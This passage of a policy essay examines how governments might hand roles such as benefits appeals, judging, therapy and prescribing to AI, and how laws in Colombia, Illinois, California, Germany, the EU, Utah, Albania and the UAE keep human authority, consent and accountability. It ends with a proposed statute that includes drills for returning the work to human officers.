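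A series of handovers that weakens voters' ability to change course may not be legitimate, even if elected representatives approved every step. Democracies often end up with large changes that nobody approved as a whole, such as cities built around cars, but voters can still choose to rebuild those cities, slowly and at great expense.

On the view that authority must be conferred, a legislature's approval of a handover counts partly because citizens can later withdraw it. If the last few handovers leave citizens unable to withdraw approval for any role, those handovers also undermine the approval of the earlier ones. A series of legitimate handovers can therefore produce an illegitimate result, though a large number of handovers isn't enough to show that this has happened. Legislators would need to consider how many roles the state could take back at once, which they can't learn by examining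 each office separately.

### People who can't yet consent

Even a legislature that openly approved all 100 handovers would represent only the people who could vote for it, and nobody can consent on behalf of someone born 30 years from now. Parents decide for their children, but only until the children grow up. Constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, which seems acceptable largely because those people can amend them.

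In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested that constitutions and laws should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. The law authorising the benefits system could likewise expire unless the legislature renewed it. But if no officers were ready to take over, the legislature would have little choice about renewing it. We can't get the consent of later generations, but we can leave them trained people, usable records and the money to run the office differently.

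### Reasons to think control would survive

Earlier machines raised similar fears. Farm machinery replaced most agricultural workers in rich countries, yet ordinary people there gained political power over the same period. Farm workers could move to factories and offices. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* replies that AI can replace a much broader range of skills and do the work in people's place. The disagreement is about whether workers displaced by AI would also have other jobs to move to.

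Institutions might still need people even after almost complete automation. In the economic model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), income from work can survive if the remaining human work becomes valuable enough. For example, if people's share of tasks fell from 10% to 1% but each task paid twenty times as much, their total income from work would double. However, a few highly paid workers might not use their bargaining power for everyone else.

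Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most no longer work, but many governments treat them well because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that younger people run those governments and expect to be pensioners themselves. Still, the example shows that people can have political influence without anyone needing their labour.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it down. People organise, resist and sometimes refuse a technology, and he thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. The bank workers' union is small-scale evidence for his view. But workers have most power to resist before their employer replaces them, so opposition that begins after the handovers may come too late.

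*The Division of Understanding* (2026), a mathematical model of democratic accountability, finds that automating a layer of an organisation raises average human understanding if the people in that layer understand less than average. The average can rise simply because those people have left. If an agency dismissed 80 clerks who each understood a small part of its work and kept 20 managers who understood more, its average would go up, but it might have nobody left who could decide an appeal.

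### Practising a return to human officers

The office could test whether it can take the role back by having an independent inspector switch the system off for two weeks each year, without warning. About 385 appeals would arrive during that time. The four remaining officers could decide 77 of them, and 16 former officers on a paid reserve list could decide the other 308.

Independent reviewers would then compare the reservists' error rate with their old rate of 8%, which would mean about 25 mistakes. A single drill would give only a rough answer, but several would show whether the reservists' skills were declining. The inspector should also have a second supplier take over some appeals using only the office's records.

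The government would have to switch off many systems in the same fortnight to test the argument from accumulation. If any one office could manage without its system while the others kept theirs, but 30 offices could not all do so at the same time, the legislature would have found a limit to how many handovers it could reverse at once.

Drills can't show whether governments would go on serving people they no longer needed. One sign would be how long they take to withdraw an automated system after a court rules against it or voters reject it, and whether that time grows as they replace more staff. Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison, because their governments depend less on citizens' taxes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a large change of this kind. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its courts,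 police and ministries.

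## Laws, licences and appointments, and their limits

A legislature that wanted the benefits office to hold such drills would have to require them by law. Existing laws on AI in official and professional roles tend to be narrower, covering one role or one kind of decision. Some reserve the role for people. Others let software decide certain cases, give rights to the person affected, or put duties on whoever supplies and uses the system. Utah has licensed one system on a trial basis, and Albania has given another the title of minister.

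### Colombia's rule for judges

Colombia's rule came from a dispute over medical fees. A mother in extreme poverty went to court because a health insurer was charging her autistic son for his treatment. In January 2023 an appeal judge upheld a ruling in the family's favour and included answers from ChatGPT 3.5 in his judgment. Colombia's constitutional court (Corte Constitucional) then had to determine, in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), whether the judge or the chatbot had decided the case.

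The court let the judgment stand because the judge had identified the relevant law and decided the case before he consulted ChatGPT. Judges may use AI for administration, for research, and to correct or summarise text, but they must interpret the facts, weigh the evidence, give reasons and reach the decision themselves. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), the council that runs Colombia's courts, explains in its guide to the ruling that a decision made by AI without a judge's own assessment is invalid.

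This rule serves authorisation and reasons more than competence. The court based it on the right to due process, which entitles Colombians to a judge whom the law has designated in advance, and it held that this means a human judge. It also worried about invented facts and bias, but a more accurate chatbot would still not be the designated judge. (The court did call its guidance a first approximation that courts should reassess as the technology changes.)

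It is less clear how anyone would detect a violation. In its summary, the court inferred from the order of the written judgment that the judge had decided before consulting ChatGPT, since his own conclusion comes before the chatbot's answers. But a judge who consulted ChatGPT first could write his judgment in the same order.

Disclosure might help. The Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024) adopted detailed guidelines, which the Universidad de los Andes lists as mandatory and in force. Under these guidelines, judges must tell the parties that they used AI, where its output appears, what data they gave it, what it can and can't do, and why they needed it. They also shouldn't ask a general-purpose chatbot how to resolve a case. The judge in this case disclosed his questions and ChatGPT's answers, but the court still found his disclosure incomplete and some of ChatGPT's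 information inaccurate.

### Therapists in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* took effect on 1 August 2025 and allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. Therapists may use AI to arrange appointments or prepare notes, as long as they take full responsibility for it. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself, conduct any part of the therapy with clients, detect their emotions, or produce treatment plans that the therapist hasn't reviewed and approved. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

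Under the Act, a therapist who wants to use AI on a recorded session must first tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get her specific agreement, which she can withdraw. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count. But the Act doesn't allow her to have an AI therapist, even with her consent and however well it performs. This applies even to people who would find a machine less embarrassing to talk to, as some Woebot users did.

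She can still talk to a chatbot that isn't presented as a therapist. The Act exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and don't claim to offer therapy, so a company might avoid the Act by selling the same software as a wellness companion. That may not work, because the Act defines therapy broadly enough to include services that "improve" someone's mental health.

### Firing decisions in California

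California chose a weaker rule for employers, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which will apply from 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bans relying *solely* on an automated system to fire or discipline an employee. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes it more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

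An employer that relies "primarily" on the system must have a person corroborate the decision. If the person can't, or finds the system's output inaccurate or misleading, the employer must not use the output. The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice that the system was the main basis for the decision, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that it used. The statute doesn't define "primarily", so some employers will probably say the system was only one of several factors and send no notice.

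The check could also be superficial, since the reviewer may use the same data as the software instead of consulting personnel files or interviewing witnesses. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a worker because her broken scanner recorded only half of her parcels. A manager who checks the scanner's records will see the same low number and can honestly say that it supports the recommendation. He would learn that the scanner was broken only by asking her or her colleagues.

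Under the law, once someone shows in a legal action that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to show that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement, but the agreement must say so explicitly and provide its own protection from management by algorithm. A single employee could rarely negotiate this kind of consent.

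Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and would have required most employers to give notice before using the software. HR Dive reports that Newsom objected to requiring notices from businesses that used even innocuous tools. His objection has some merit, since few people need notice of software that arranges their shifts, but hiring software can keep someone from getting a job too.

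### Automatic decisions in Germany and Australia

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let a public authority issue a decision entirely by machine, which Colombia forbids its judges to do. A legal provision must allow the automation, and the decision must involve neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An office manager therefore can't introduce full automation just by buying software. This roughly matches the view that authority must be conferred.

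The limit on judgement is narrower than it sounds, because German lawyers use "margin of judgement" only for the fairly rare questions on which courts defer to officials. A vague phrase such as "good cause" usually leaves no such margin, since a court can decide for itself what the phrase means. The section might therefore allow a machine to reject the claimant who left her job to take her father to dialysis.

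In Germany, a separate rule for benefits, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automatic process would miss. The father's dialysis is one such fact, but the rule helps only if the process can detect that it has missed something.

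An Australian case shows what can go wrong when the law doesn't settle whether a machine's output is a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to say a payment of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He paid it, but the tax office later said he still owed interest because the official who had entered his details into a letter template had never decided to waive it.

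Two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, as well as some outward expression of that conclusion. They also held that nobody had considered waiving the interest. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation.

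The majority's rule seems to protect people from decisions that nobody made, yet it worked against Pintarich, who wanted the letter to count. It could also harm someone who wants to challenge an automated refusal but can appeal only against a "decision". Australia's social security law avoids this problem by treating a computer's decision under the Act as a decision by the head of the department. That makes the legal position clear, but the Robodebt scheme showed that it does little to guarantee good decisions or honesty from the people in charge.

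### Rights under European data law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

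The word "solely" is an obvious weakness, because an organisation can avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice partly addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a low score from the agency, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. This test is sensible because it depends on what determined the result rather than on who formally made the decision.

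The court strengthened the right to reasons in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A person can demand an explanation that she can understand of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data, and a complicated formula is not enough. In principle this entitles her to a faithful explanation, though she would find it hard to tell whether she had received one.

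In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender could then automate its refusals more confidently. Applicants would keep their right to contest a refusal, but they would have to rely on it more.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before anybody complains. It generally treats AI as high-risk if courts use it to help research or apply the law, or if public authorities use it to assess who is eligible for essential benefits. Suppliers must test and document these systems, keep their error rates at an appropriate level, and design them so that people can oversee them. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but that a human must still make the final decision.

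Under the Act, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. An office that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These are good requirements, but the Act doesn't set a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. An office could train two reviewers, give each a way to stop the system and still send them 5,000 rulings a year to review.

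These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts and benefits, so for now Europeans have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

### Utah's trial licence

A doctor normally gets a licence by training and passing exams. In January 2026 Utah waived rules for one company, Doctronic, so that its software could do some of a doctor's work. The Utah Department of Commerce calls this the first state-approved program in the US that lets AI legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The agreement runs for 12 months, according to Deseret News (2026).

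The software can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control. According to Medical Economics (2026), patients must have a chronic condition and already be on a stable treatment. The pilot excludes new diagnoses, riskier drugs and drugs that need regular laboratory tests. The software must pass the case to a doctor if two drugs might interact or the patient reports worrying symptoms.

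Utah gives the software more independence in stages, much as Volokh suggested for judges. A doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that someone reviews a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. By the rule of three, even if those 250 renewals contained no serious errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 60 serious errors a year in a class with 5,000 annual renewals. The later sampling therefore matters more than the initial check.

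The state published results after five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the clinicians who reviewed the software's recommendations agreed with it in most cases. Doctronic had already claimed that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. This is encouraging but rather weak evidence, partly because the clinicians reviewed the software's recommendations without first making their own decisions. Most renewal requests from stable patients are also probably safe to approve. If 97 out of 100 requests should be approved, software that approved all of them would agree with careful doctors 97% of the time and miss every dangerous case. The state should report how many unsafe renewals the software stopped, how many it let through, and what happened to the patients.

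On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, and the state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of licensing felt blindsided. Their surprise doesn't make the agreement invalid, but it is odd to test a new kind of prescriber without first involving the people who license doctors.

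In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the software should have to see patients' existing health records. It weighed the advantages against the information usually available for renewals across the US. This is the right comparison for deciding whether the software does as well as current practice, because doctors don't always have the full record either. But a patient's own doctor, unlike the software, may remember a fall the patient forgot to mention.

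The agreement with Doctronic (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) grants relief from particular rules but does not endorse the company's use of AI, and Doctronic must still obey every law that the agreement doesn't waive. Patients could easily miss this distinction, since most people would take the state's permission to mean that the state considers the software safe. Utah's method is still the best one discussed here for measuring competence before a wider handover. It would also be fairly easy to reverse, because the state's doctors are still renewing prescriptions.

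### Albania's minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement, the state's purchase of goods and services. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's website for public services. Rama said that it would take over decisions about tenders step by step, and promised that this would make tenders free of corruption.

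The title of minister overstated the legal status of Diella, Albania's AI system. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for election to parliament, and software isn't. The president's decree on the new government instead made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual AI minister, so he is legally responsible for Diella. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional and protested when Diella addressed parliament by video.

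The title therefore doesn't show that Diella holds a minister's role. A minister can propose policy, sign orders, answer questions in parliament and resign. Diella could recommend a winning bid without any of these powers. That would be assistance if an official really chose the winner, but if officials had to accept its choice, Diella would have taken over an important part of the role, whatever its title. In October 2025 Rama announced 83 more AI assistants for his party's members of parliament. They would follow debates and suggest replies, which is clearly assistance.

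Software cannot take a bribe, so Rama's argument about corruption deserves consideration. But people still write the tender's requirements, set the weights for price and quality, and control the data. A corrupt official could influence any of these and then let Diella announce the result. A losing bidder needs to know who made those choices and who can reverse them, and she cannot learn either from Diella's title of minister.

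### The United Arab Emirates' plan

In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced a much larger handover: it wants AI agents to run half of its government services within two years, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report. The plan calls AI an "executive partner" that would make decisions and carry them out with no person involved, and that "improves in real time". Taken literally, this is succession on a national scale, though "half of government services" could include anything from renewing a parking permit to refusing someone residency.

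The government of the Emirates can authorise its officials to use AI, but this is hardly democratic, because most residents are foreigners who can't vote there. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a migrant worker who loses his residency because the system can't read his employer's documents. He would have had no say in the plan and might have to leave the country before anyone corrected the mistake.

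A system that "improves in real time" could also change until its authorisation no longer covers what it does. The government might approve a system that is generous to widows with conflicting records, and find a month later that it has become stricter.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless, mostly because older, simpler systems failed in Europe, Australia and the United States. Those failures don't show that current AI would make as many mistakes. Their worry about an appeals process that sends people from one automated system to another is more persuasive, because it would matter even if mistakes were rare. They also object that the government judges ministries by how quickly they adopt AI, which gives ministers a reason not to switch off a bad system.

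### Matching the methods to the five criteria

None of these methods provides competence, reasons, authorisation, consent and accountability all together.

| Method | What it serves best | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserving decisions for judges in Colombia | Authorisation and reasons | Whether judges decide better than AI would |
| Reserving therapy for licensed people in Illinois | Accountability, and consent to minor uses of AI | Clients who would prefer an AI therapist |
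| Requiring a human check on firing in California | Accountability and some reasons | Whether the check uses any new evidence |
| Permitting automatic decisions in Germany and Australia | Authorisation | How accurate the system has to be |
| Individual rights under the GDPR | Reasons, consent and a way to contest decisions | People who don't know they should complain |
| Safeguards under the EU AI Act | Competence and accountability | Who is entitled to hand over the role |
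| Utah's trial licence | Competence and limited authorisation | Whether agreement with doctors means that patients are safe |
| Albania's title of minister | Accountability, through the prime minister | Which decisions the system actually makes |
| The UAE's plan | Authorisation by the government | Residents' consent and their access to a person |

The methods can conflict, so combining the best part of each may not work. If Utah had adopted Illinois's rule for prescriptions, it could not have run its trial or learned from it how well the software worked.

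### When a person signs what a machine decided

Most of these rules depend on distinguishing a person's decision from a machine's, and a signature doesn't show which it is. In a Colombian criminal case that El Cronista describes, a court uploaded a signed file containing analysis of the evidence and conclusions about the defendant's guilt. The court said that someone had uploaded it by mistake and that it wasn't the final decision. Colombia's Supreme Court found signs that generative AI had structured the analysis, and moved the case to another judge because the document raised reasonable doubts about the first judge's neutrality.

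If the file had stayed on the court's computer until the trial ended, the defendant might have received the same document as an ordinary judgment, with a human judge's signature and several pages of reasons. He would have had no way to find out how much of the decision was hers or his.

Rules that ban only decisions made entirely by AI make this worse, because the easiest way to comply is to add a human signature. The SCHUFA case suggests a better approach of looking at how closely the final decision follows the system's output. A regulator could compare the two across thousands of cases and, where they almost always agree, plant some mistakes in the output to see whether reviewers catch them, as the benefits office could do with its own reviewers.

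### Private roles

Some of the legal demands on governments do not apply to private organisations. Germany's section 35a applies to public authorities, and Colombia's ruling rests on a right to due process in court. A company usually needs no statute before it lets software reject job applicants or tenants, because it already has a legal right to choose them. The GDPR, Illinois and California do regulate private decisions, but they mostly restrict how a company uses its power to decide, not whether it may have that power.

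The law is right to demand more of a court than of a shop, because a shop's customers can go elsewhere. But this reason fails if every large employer buys the same screening software. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects could then lose access to most of the jobs in her field, even though no single employer has much power over her.

Legal protection can have strange gaps. California's new law covers the state government as an employer. If the benefits office were in California, the law would protect an officer whom software recommended firing, but a claimant whose payments were stopped by software would have to rely on other laws.

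### Finding out that AI decided

Nobody can enforce these rules without knowing that AI was involved. In a survey of more than 3,000 Colombian court workers published by the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), 30% said they used AI at work. Most uses are allowed, so the survey doesn't suggest that they were breaking the rules, and 91% wanted guidelines. But a person who loses in court can't tell whether the judge used AI to correct his spelling or asked it for the answer.

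People already suspect that AI has been used in other public decisions. In a case that the Corte Constitucional examined in 2026, candidates for judgeships complained that officials had used generative AI to write the reasons for decisions on their requests for review, without enough transparency or human control. They relied on the 2024 ruling about ChatGPT. People can only make such a complaint if the text gives them some clue that AI was used, and there will be fewer clues as AI writing improves.

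California's law requires employers to disclose their reliance on AI, but an employer that breaks the rule about checking decisions may also break the disclosure rule. The civil penalty is $500 for each violation. If a proper check costs $180 of a manager's time, skipping it saves money unless the employer expects to pay the penalty at least 36% of the time. State officials can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, so the financial risk would be higher than this for a company that ignored the law completely, though it might not be for one that occasionally skipped a check.

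Disclosure should therefore not depend only on people who have a reason to hide their use of AI. Courts and agencies could automatically record when staff use an AI system and what it produces, and let independent inspectors compare a sample of these records with the final decisions. Staff could still use a chatbot on their own phones, but inspectors would catch most routine use.

### Counting the handovers

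These laws address whether AI should make a particular kind of decision, but none covers how many other roles the government has already handed over. They therefore wouldn't reveal the problem of the 100 offices that couldn't all return to human officers at once. The UAE plan does set a total, but as a target, not a limit.

California has made a small start on measurement with a separate law that will require employers to say in notices of large layoffs when AI or other automation was a substantial cause, according to the National Law Review. From January 2027 they must list the jobs affected, the functions they are automating and the type of technology, and the state will publish summaries. The summaries will cover lost jobs but not transferred powers, and will omit people who leave gradually without being replaced. A government could apply the same idea to its own decisions by having every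 agency report which powers it had given to software, how many people could still exercise them and how long it would take to train more.

### A statute for the benefits office

A legislature that took all five criteria seriously could let the benefits office use its system under these conditions:

1. The system may decide only the roughly 7,000 appeals a year that depend on records. Officers decide the other 3,000. The permission ends after three years unless the legislature renews it.
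2. In law, the system's rulings are decisions of the office, and a claimant can appeal against them to a person who doesn't work there.
3. For each type of appeal, officers decide the first 250 without seeing the system's rulings, and a random 10% after that. If the system exceeds a published error rate, it stops deciding appeals of that type. The checks start again whenever the supplier changes the model.
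4. Each ruling gives the rule and the evidence behind it, and says that software made the decision. Inspectors rerun a few hundred appeals a year with one fact changed, to find out whether the stated reasons affected the result.
5. A claimant can choose an officer and must get a decision within eight weeks. Accepting the website's terms of use doesn't count as choosing the system.
6. A named director can suspend the system and must answer to the legislature for her conduct, even after she leaves. The office compensates people for wrong decisions without making them prove that anyone was careless.
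7. The office publishes any important change in advance and answers comments from the public. Caputo points out that the people affected often know things that an agency doesn't, and a welfare adviser may be the first to notice that a change will hurt people who are paid every four weeks.
8. An inspector switches the system off without warning each year, and the office reports to a national register how quickly it could return to human officers.

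These conditions would reduce the savings but not eliminate them. Suppose that 20% of the 7,000 claimants with records-only appeals choose to have an officer decide. Officers would then decide those 1,400 appeals and the 3,000 that need judgement, and would also check 10% of the remaining 5,600. They would handle 4,960 appeals in total, which would take ten officers instead of 20. If there were ten types of records-only appeal, the initial checks would raise the number of officers to about 15 in the first year.

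At the same error rates, officers would get 352 of their 4,400 appeals wrong and the system would get 280 of its 5,600 wrong, before any corrections from the checks. That makes 632 mistakes, 168 fewer than the office makes now and 132 more than the system would make if it decided everything. Some of the extra mistakes would affect claimants who had chosen an officer, but others would affect people whose appeals the law had reserved for officers.

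The ten officers would also make it easier to take the role back. If the legislature switched the system off, they could decide about half of the incoming appeals. The queue would still grow while the office trained ten more officers, but at only a little over half the rate it would with two reviewers.
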